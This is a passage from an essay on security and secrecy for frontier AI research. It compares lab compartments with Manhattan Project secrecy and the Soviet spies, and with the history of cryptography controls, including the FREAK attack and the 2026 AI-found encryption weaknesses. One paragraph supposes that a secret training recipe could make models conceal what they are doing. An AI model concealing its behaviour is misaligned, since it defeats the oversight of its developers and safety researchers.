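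An AI company could adopt all of these measures without help from the state. They work best against someone like Snowden, who took files in bulk. In 2017 another NSA contractor, Reality Winner, printed a single report of about five pages and mailed it to a news website. The agency's records of who had printed the report soon led investigators to her, but only after she had leaked it. Winner went to prison, which may deter others, but a company that traces a leaked training recipe to an employee still can't make the recipe secret again.

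Vetting files are also worth stealing. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the records of about 22 million people from its personnel office, including millions of fingerprints and completed SF-86 forms, the questionnaires used for security clearances. The records could also expose people who weren't in them. Jeffrey Ladish explains that because the CIA kept its staff records elsewhere, an American diplomat who should have had a file but didn't was probably a CIA officer. The press reported at the time that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

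A set of private SF-86s would give a foreign spy a list of a company's most important researchers, with their debts and their relatives abroad. If each of 5,000 employees had a 200-kilobyte file, the set would total one gigabyte, which a thief could copy out over a one-megabit-per-second connection in just over two hours. The companies that would hold these files are the ones reviewers placed at or just below SL3. They could reduce the danger by recording only the result of each check and destroying the answers, but they would then have nothing to compare with the answers at the next check. They could also leave the files with the government, but thieves took such files from the government in 2015.

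### Compartments and safety research

Compartments may also hide safety problems. Suppose ALPINE's recipe makes models more likely to conceal what they are doing. A safety researcher outside the compartment would see the odd behaviour but not the recipe that caused it, and the people inside might not know what to look for. Publication reviews could also keep the problem from outside scientists. RAND's ISL2 calls for protecting whistleblowers, but only those who report security concerns. An employee worried about the model itself would need similar protection.

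Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, since most people in an AI company don't need to read the weights of its best model. This is a good argument for weights but a weaker one for research ideas, because most of the research staff may need to know about a useful training method.

A better reply is that a company can choose what to keep secret and from whom. It can keep ALPINE's recipe secret, publish its safety methods, and give its safety researchers access to every compartment. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the recipe each year, as assumed earlier, adding ten safety researchers to the thirty people who know it raises the yearly risk from about 3 per cent to about 4 per cent. That increase seems worth accepting to have someone check what the recipe does. ISL5 wouldn't allow this arrangement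 for the top compartments, so each would need its own safety researchers.

Outside evaluators can test how a model behaves without knowing its training recipe, but they can't check the company's claims about how it trained the model unless the company lets at least one of them into the compartment.

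## Atomic secrets in the United States, 1939 to 1979

RAND recommends protecting the most valuable research ideas with compartments, guarded sites and limits on travel. These measures go back to the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War. Before the project began, a few physicists had already started keeping atomic research secret on their own initiative, against the wishes of most of their colleagues.

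### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. In 1935 he proposed that specialists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

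In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms could split. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each split atom released. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention the idea. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

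Fermi's group had found the same thing and reluctantly agreed to delay its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a specific plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals, which would record who came first but delay printing, and laboratories in friendly countries would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and several American groups agreed to take part.

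The French refused to join the pact, which ended it because it needed every capable laboratory. They doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees, and they feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke it. They had also seen an American press release that wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with their discovery. In April they published an estimate that each split atom released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). After reading it, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

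Szilard tried again in 1940 and had more success. He held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one that suggested a route to plutonium. A government committee had declined to act, telling the physicists to censor themselves if they wished. In June two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't seen the connection with fission, published the first step towards plutonium. Amid the protests that followed, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, though it had no legal authority to do so. He expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, which answered one of the French objections. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium, it submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but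 the details weren't published until after the war, according to a book review in Inference.

By then German troops were overrunning France, and physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier now accepted it. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on fission had vanished from the journals, concluded that it had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

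### The disputed graphite figure

The most famous success that people claim for this censorship is keeping secret a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was plentiful, while the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. Fermi made the measurement in 1940 and found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret.

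German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, turned to heavy water, and never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon's absorption might have changed the course of the war. Aschenbrenner goes further in Situational Awareness, writing that the error "ultimately doomed" the German effort.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They recalculated the wartime results for neutron absorption in graphite. A German calculation had put the most that carbon could absorb in a working reactor at 7.8 millibarns. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured 9.2 for the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. The correct value was about 7.7, so Bothe's figure was about a fifth too high, but the graphite was still far too poor to be practical.

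Bothe mostly blamed the carbon itself, but traces of boron caused much of the trouble. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, found the boron within months. By February 1942 the German army knew about it too, but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany was also desperately short of coke, which it needed for steel as well as graphite.

The Americans solved the same problem with an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and a wartime order that gave them priority use of a manufacturer's furnaces. Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 itself came from a faulty experiment, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

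Publishing the figure might have made the Germans look for impurities sooner. But Werner Heisenberg, who led much of the German work, had predicted the same value in 1939, and Hanle found the impurity without American help. Neither finding led to better coke. German secrecy may have prolonged the confusion, because the army distributed reports only to those who needed to know, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. The episode is therefore poor evidence that withholding one result can ruin a rival's programme.

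### Fences outside, talk inside

President Roosevelt approved the bomb project in March 1942 and demanded "absolute secrecy". The project's leaders hid it from Congress as well as from Germany. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that they feared Congress more in one respect, since the Germans probably couldn't stop the project but Congress could cut off its money.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided the work into compartments. About 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian efforts, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Only a few hundred knew enough to give a foreign power sweeping information, and many of the others did not know they were working on a bomb.

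The scientists who designed the weapon lived at Los Alamos, an isolated site in New Mexico. A nine-and-a-half-foot fence with alarms and 159 floodlights surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. Guards checked coloured badges. Censors read private mail, and security staff listened to some telephone calls. At first residents could leave the area only in emergencies (Department of Energy, *Scientists and Security*). The physicist Richard Feynman sent his wife puzzles in code, and the censors promptly questioned him about them (Nuclear Museum).

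The Manhattan Project's official history records over 1,500 cases in which secret information reached people who weren't allowed to have it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most seem to have been accidents. In 1943 investigators traced a series of alarming sermons about uranium 235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. At Los Alamos, night patrols collected about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away.

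Groves wanted the scientists in uniform and under military discipline, but gave up the idea because so many of those he needed objected. Edward Condon, a physicist who had come to help run the laboratory, resigned within weeks over compartmentalization. He told the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that it meant doing the job "with three hands tied behind your back", according to the laboratory history *Here's your damned organization chart*.

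In June 1943 Oppenheimer set a looser rule at Los Alamos. Staff could read any document that would help them work better and could talk freely, though he urged them to think before they spoke. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that it revealed too much, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves kept some barriers between sites, even where Los Alamos badly needed the information.

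Los Alamos had a perimeter like that of RAND's ISL5 but allowed much freer discussion inside than ISL5 would. An AI company could copy this arrangement for a team that has to combine many ideas. Its security would depend heavily on whom the company let in, since a spy at a similar colloquium would hear nearly everything.

### Fuchs, Hall and the vetting that missed them

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who came to America with the British mission. In New York in 1944 he worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs, and he was one of three Britons with complete access to that research. He then spent almost two years at Los Alamos. He gave Soviet intelligence detailed figures on his work in both places, including the design of the plutonium bomb. After the war he attended a high-level meeting on the hydrogen bomb and passed on what he knew of those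 plans, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union. His account of the plutonium bomb was less complete than Fuchs's but useful for checking it. Neither man knew the other was a spy, so where their reports agreed, Soviet scientists had good reason to think the design was genuine.

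The project accepted Fuchs because Britain vouched for him, and the Americans made no inquiries of their own out of respect for a sovereign ally. The British government knew that the Gestapo had named him as a communist, but it could not check this, and a Nazi police file must have seemed a poor guide to loyalty. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy adds that the project was hiring tens of thousands of people in a hurry, and that its security officers were also looking for German and Japanese agents while the Soviet Union was an ally.

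Vetting could also be too strict. In February 1942 the US Navy refused a clearance to Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission, because he had signed political petitions. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, overruled the Navy. He argued that scientists who already understood the subject might be safer inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it.

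Once Fuchs was inside, the daily rules didn't expose him, because he had a reputation for obeying them scrupulously. Software that looks for unusual behaviour might catch someone like Linwei Ding, who copied thousands of pages at Google, but Fuchs was entitled to read what he betrayed and understood it well enough to explain it from memory. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that although Groves's security forces eavesdropped and read mail, they caught no spy at Los Alamos.

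Codebreakers found Fuchs by decrypting Soviet messages from 1944. British and American investigators matched a cover name in the messages to him in August 1949, and he confessed the following January. Hall was still free when the Armed Forces Security Agency (1950), the forerunner of the NSA, wrote that the FBI had identified and arrested every major figure in the ring. Prosecutors never charged Hall, partly because they would have had to reveal that the United States could read the messages.

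Other spies' names took much longer to emerge. The public first heard of George Koval in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award (Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*). Historians exposed Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, only in 2019, more than seventy years after his spying (The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*). A theft of model weights could stay hidden in the same way.

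### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test and years earlier than American forecasters had expected, as The Nation notes. The bomb copied the American plutonium design.

Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet programme one to two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee estimated that four people together had saved it 18 months or more, though it had no proof that one of them, Bruno Pontecorvo, had spied before he fled to the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway later judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies a saving of two or three years.

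All of these are judgements about what would have happened without the spying. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen material and repeated the work themselves. Most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets had to work out most of how to do that alone. Still, checking a design that works is usually quicker than finding one, and the spies helped them avoid some expensive dead ends. The Americans had built three kinds of uranium separation plant before they knew which was best.

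If spying saved the Soviet Union one to three years, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to between five and seven. Groves would have thought that worthwhile. As Wellerstein explains, the better-informed generals never expected to keep the bomb from other countries forever, only to make it slower and more expensive to build. By that standard, the secrecy partly worked, even with spies in the most sensitive laboratory.

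### Information that is born secret

Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the government disclosed part of the secret in the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked. Groves hoped that a clear line between public and secret information would stop former employees and journalists from revealing more. Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide and relied on spies for some of what it left out.

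In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave a civilian commission control of atomic energy and created a legal category called "restricted data". The category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as quoted in Physics World, along with data on producing bomb material and using it for power. Information stayed restricted unless the commission released it.

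Ordinary classification starts when an official decides that something is secret. Information that fits the definition of restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, which lawyers call "born secret". On this reading, a physicist who has never worked for the government may not publish a new bomb design thought up at home. The Federation of American Scientists calls the policy "constitutionally questionable". In 2001 the government applied it to an Australian company's privately developed method of separating uranium with lasers.

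The 1946 Act also gave the government ownership of all bomb material in the country and ended nearly all sharing with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The Act suited a weapons programme but left no room for a nuclear power industry, so Congress rewrote it in 1954. Companies could now own and run reactors under licence, and those with cleared staff could get permits to see the restricted data they needed. The commission also released much information about reactors. Information about weapons and the production of their material was still "born secret".

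Congress could write a similar law for algorithmic insights, but it would restrict many more people. In 1946 almost nobody could do much with a bomb design without material the government owned. A student today can think of a better training method and test it on rented chips, often without knowing that a company has already found it and kept it secret. Such a law would make that student's notes a state secret and could criminalize ordinary work in computer science.

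### *United States v. Progressive*

The main court test of the doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used public documents and interviews to work out the general principle of the hydrogen bomb for an article in *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He had no clearance and no access to restricted data, as Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* explains. He wanted to show that the secrecy mainly prevented citizens from debating nuclear weapons.

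The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the article. American courts almost never block publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The magazine argued that Morland's sources were public, so there was no secret left to protect. The government replied that the law covered the information wherever he had found it, and that combining scattered facts could itself be dangerous.

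In March Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He accepted that the article wouldn't let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers, which described past events, and pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed such injunctions. He reasoned that the magazine could still publish later if he was wrong to stop the article, but that wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

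The government's case then collapsed because of events outside the courtroom. Officials' objections to particular passages had indicated which of Morland's guesses were right. A researcher for the defence had found mistakenly declassified weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, wrote a long letter to a senator containing much of the same information. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September 1979, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

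No appeal court ever ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional. Morland's article did less harm than the judge feared, partly because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had also already built hydrogen bombs. The practical lesson is that an official who tries to suppress a paper tells rivals it is worth reading. This would be a serious problem in AI, where researchers post new papers every day and a rival's main difficulty may be knowing which ones matter.

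### Four conditions, and whether AI shares them

**Scarce material.** Shortages of uranium and plutonium probably slowed the Soviet programme more than secrecy did. The Western allies had bought up much of the world's good uranium ore, which made it harder for the Soviet Union to build a bomb from separated uranium. The stolen plutonium design helped it get round the shortage. Advanced chips play a partly similar role in frontier AI. More efficient training methods reduce the number of chips a country needs, much as the plutonium design reduced the need for good ore, which is a reason to protect those methods from a rival that is short of chips. A shortage of chips does much less to protect finished weights, since one server can run a stolen copy.

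**The atomic project had a single state customer.** The US government bought every bomb and owned the factories, so secrecy lost the project no sales. If the rules slowed the work, the government could spend more. AI companies have millions of paying customers, so this condition holds only for a model that a company builds for a government or keeps for its own research, as the SL5 draft assumes.

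Dean estimated in 1950 that about 150 Americans knew how to make the bomb. An AI company may likewise be able to limit the details of one training method to a few dozen people, as Aschenbrenner argues, but many thousands of researchers outside that group, in several countries, have the skill to find the same method independently.

Even a small group may contain a spy. If the "few hundred" people with wide atomic knowledge numbered 300, the three proven spies whom the Joint Committee counted among them made up 1 per cent. At that rate, a compartment of thirty people would have about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one spy. The rate may well be lower among AI researchers, since communism attracted many young scientists in the 1930s and the wartime vetting was hurried. But a foreign government can also recruit spies by appealing to patriotism.

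Atomic bombs had no consumer market, so nobody could buy one and study how it behaved. Hiroshima showed the world that the bomb worked but revealed very little about how to make one. Frontier AI has almost none of this protection, since anyone with an account can test a model or distil it.

Nuclear technology became harder to protect once it had commercial uses. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had an ordinary job at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium for power stations. The job gave him access to Urenco's secret centrifuge designs. He took them home to Pakistan, which used them to make material for its bomb.

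## Cryptography as a controlled technology, from the 1970s to 2026

Cryptography is a closer precedent for AI than the atomic bomb is. An encryption method is only mathematics, so anyone who learns it can run it on an ordinary computer, whereas Khan needed factories to use the centrifuge designs he took. Banks and shops also want encryption as much as armies do. American officials tried hardest to control it just as its civilian market was appearing.

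### One discovery, made twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by courier. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, secret key that unlocks it. In the best-known version, RSA, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but working back from 3,233 to the two primes takes longer, and for numbers hundreds of digits long the inventors knew of no practical way to do it.

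James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, wrote in January 1970 that two people could exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a form of RSA encryption in November 1973. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. GCHQ kept all three discoveries secret.

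In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public keys, along with a method like Williamson's that they had found independently. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described RSA in 1977, about four years after Cocks (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*). GCHQ began publishing its own papers only in December 1997. Ellis had died a few days earlier (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Diffie accepted that the British had invented public-key cryptography in parallel (Times Higher Education, *Going to war over prime numbers*).

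GCHQ's secrecy kept public-key cryptography from civilians for two to six years, depending on which part of the invention is counted, and continued for another twenty after the ideas were public. GCHQ seems to have gained little from its head start. As late as December 1977, Ellis wrote that people were considering possible applications. The agency could send keys by courier, so it probably needed the invention less than the companies that would soon be selling things to strangers over computer networks.

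### A letter and two secrecy orders

The NSA conceded that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but it still "regarded the technique as classified", according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. That position was close to the "born secret" rule for atomic data, though Congress had passed no such law for cryptography.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that it might be breaking arms export laws by distributing articles on encryption. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Bobby Ray Inman, who had just become the agency's director, denied that it was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

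Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer whether his group could still present its work at a symposium that October. The lawyer thought so, but added that if a court disagreed, the university could neither pay Hellman's fine nor go to jail for him. Because Stanford would have found students harder to defend, Hellman gave the talk himself while two students stood beside him on the stage, and nobody prosecuted any of the three.

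Hellman had earlier tried to keep out of the NSA's way, but its staff wouldn't tell him which subjects to avoid. Outsiders can't steer clear of dangerous subjects unless the agency guarding them names them, and any agency that does so gives away part of the secret.

The government did have the legal power to keep inventions secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982) writes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the order gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After an uproar in the press over both cases,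 the government withdrew the orders in June and October 1978. Several thousand secrecy orders on other inventions stayed in force.

### Asking to see papers first

Inman then sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, but Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the NSA's history calls the bill "dead on arrival". He settled for a voluntary system designed by a nine-member group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's lawyer. Authors who chose to take part would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The NSA could ask for cuts or a delay, but authors did not have to comply. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director.

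By 1982 the NSA had read about 46 papers, found a problem in two, and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. Davida, a member of the group, had voted against the voluntary plan because he expected it to lead to a compulsory one. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through.

Wallerstein thought the arrangement suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject well enough to judge the papers. Inman recalled that the system lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Machine-learning researchers now post more than 100 papers on an ordinary day, so trying to review the whole field's work before publication would be hopeless. Prior review might work for a narrow topic that only a few companies can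 study.

Research is even harder to judge before anyone has done it. The NSA also read grant proposals related to cryptography, and it approved the one that funded Rivest's work on RSA. According to the agency's history, he worded the proposal so generally that the NSA "did not spot the threat".

Inman later decided that the threat had been smaller than he feared. For years hardly anyone outside governments bought strong encryption, so foreign messages stayed readable for longer than the NSA had predicted. When asked what he would do differently, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the academics' systems could protect companies' secrets. He gave the theft of part of the F-35 fighter's design as an example of what can happen when civilian security is weak.

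### The technique IBM kept quiet

The NSA had more success keeping a company quiet than it had with professors. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks used for decades. At a workshop in September 1977, outside experts complained that IBM wouldn't explain all its design choices. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up something sensitive and that the agency had asked it not to discuss this in public.

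The secret was a technique now called differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers by studying how small changes to a message alter its coded form. IBM had built DES to resist it. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir (the S in RSA), presented the technique in 1990, and in 1994 one of the DES designers confirmed that IBM had known of it since 1974.

The technique stayed secret for sixteen years, and the secrecy made people who used DES safer, though they didn't know why. Designers elsewhere had no warning, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher of the 1980s, turned out to be very weak against the technique. Meanwhile, the NSA could try it on other countries' codes.

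The agency also wanted to weaken DES by shortening its key. A cipher's key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. IBM had planned a 64-bit key, and the NSA asked for 48 bits. They agreed on 56, which allowed 1/256 as many keys as IBM's plan.

### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 American export law put strong encryption on the same list as tanks and missiles, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 the government quickly approved ordinary software with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 computers.

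The rules produced some absurd results. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing the source code of several ciphers, but not a disk with the same code. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, later printed its code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained its publication. An appeal panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full appeal court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's case therefore left no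 binding precedent, though another appeal court held in 2000, in a case brought by a law professor, that the First Amendment protects source code.

The Bernstein panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. AI researchers could make the same argument about a training method, but hardly about a file of weights, which no one can read. The reasoning therefore supports protecting the publication of algorithmic insights more than the release of a model.

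President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods in late 1996. At first companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and let people post source code online if they notified officials. By then American companies had lost years of sales to foreign competitors. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

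The controls did give the NSA some time, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for much of the 1990s that software was American and its encryption was weak. Outsiders can't measure how much the agency read as a result. The controls also left customers abroad with poorer security, along with many Americans, who used the international version of the Netscape browser because the strong version was a nuisance to obtain.

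### The weak ciphers found again in 2015

To sell one product everywhere, software companies built both strong encryption and a weak "export-grade" version into the system that protects web pages. The browser and website selected which kind to use at the start of each connection. When the rules changed in 2000, many companies kept the weak option so old browsers would still work.

In March 2015 researchers, many of them from the French institute Inria and from Microsoft, showed how to exploit it. They called the attack FREAK, and it works like this:

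1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption, and an attacker on the same network changes the request to export-grade.
2. The website sends back a short RSA key of 512 bits.
3. The browser ought to refuse a key it didn't ask for, but a bug makes it accept.
4. The attacker factors the short key, recovers the secret that protects the connection, and can then read or alter what passes through it.

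In 1999, a large team took several months to factor a 512-bit number. By 2015 it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power, and many web servers reused the same 512-bit key until they were restarted. Apple's Safari and the browser on many Android phones had a bug that made them accept these short keys even when they hadn't requested them. More than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted still offered such keys, including the one for the NSA's public website. In May 2015 researchers published a related attack, Logjam, which exploited a flaw in how browsers and servers agreed on a cipher and so didn't need a browser bug.

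The officials who set the limits wanted encryption that a government could break and a criminal couldn't. Within about fifteen years, cheaper computing let criminals break it too, and the weak option was still available. A government that asks AI companies to build a deliberate weakness into their products runs the same risk, and AI capabilities spread much faster.

### The AI findings of December 2026

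On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. It called these discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, "a significant threat". It urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption based on different mathematics that should withstand a quantum computer. British officials confirmed an undisclosed finding but saw "no immediate threat" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

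Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them and tightened security around their best models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They also promised to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

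The statement doesn't mention a pause, but several news reports do. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reported that the NSA had also asked Google and that all three companies were complying, Anthropic since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, found it unclear whether all of them had complied. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

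According to Reuters, the NSA is also considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and to insist on seeing any important result first. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Some foreign cryptographers could lose permission to read their own work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

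Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, disagrees with part of this. She welcomes coordination with the security agencies and accepts that researchers should delay publishing a dangerous result while others repair their systems, but she objects to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. She has a stake in the field because she co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, but the joint statement cites her argument with approval.

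The best reason for a pause, which she doesn't answer, is that the work could be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal it, and reviewers had just placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's third security level. A description of a mathematical weakness may be short enough to memorise, and a pause would leave the company with fewer such results to steal.

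### How long such a finding can stay secret

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by others | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public keys | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

Secrecy was temporary in all four cases, though sixteen years is a long time in computing. The true average may be longer, because the table can't include secrets that nobody has rediscovered or declassified.

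The next interval will probably be much shorter. Two companies found weaknesses within the same few months, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones. Geo News cites estimates that put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. A Chinese company with a comparable model and enough chips could therefore repeat the search soon, and it knows from the NSA's announcement that there are weaknesses to find.

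Three months would help, but it would not be nearly enough. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, and a hospital or a small bank will take longer. Secrecy also does not protect old messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read when they can, so anything that has to stay private for ten years is at risk even if the weakness stays secret for five.

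A pause is harder to justify than secrecy about the weaknesses the companies have already found, because it does nothing to hide them and leaves rivals free to find the next ones first. According to one of the Reuters sources, the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, or most of that 90-day lead. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He is surely right over decades, but defenders mostly need a few months of secrecy to change their systems.

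People who have been briefed make the best use of those months. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and couldn't share all the details. The NSA would learn more than anyone under its proposed rules, and it breaks codes as well as protecting them. It kept differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years, but in 2026 it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected. However, it didn't say what the weakness is, so independent cryptographers can't yet check the companies' assurance that the new encryption doesn't share it.

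## Export controls on model weights, 2025 and 2026

The American fight over encryption in the 1990s was about export law, which covers sensitive civilian technology as well as weapons. The US Commerce Department has since tried twice to apply export law to AI models. Its January 2025 rule covered the weights of the largest closed models, but the next administration withdrew it before any company had to comply. In June 2026 the department sent Anthropic an emergency letter, and as a result the public lost access to Fable 5, one of the company's two best models, for 19 days.

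### The rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also controlled the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses.

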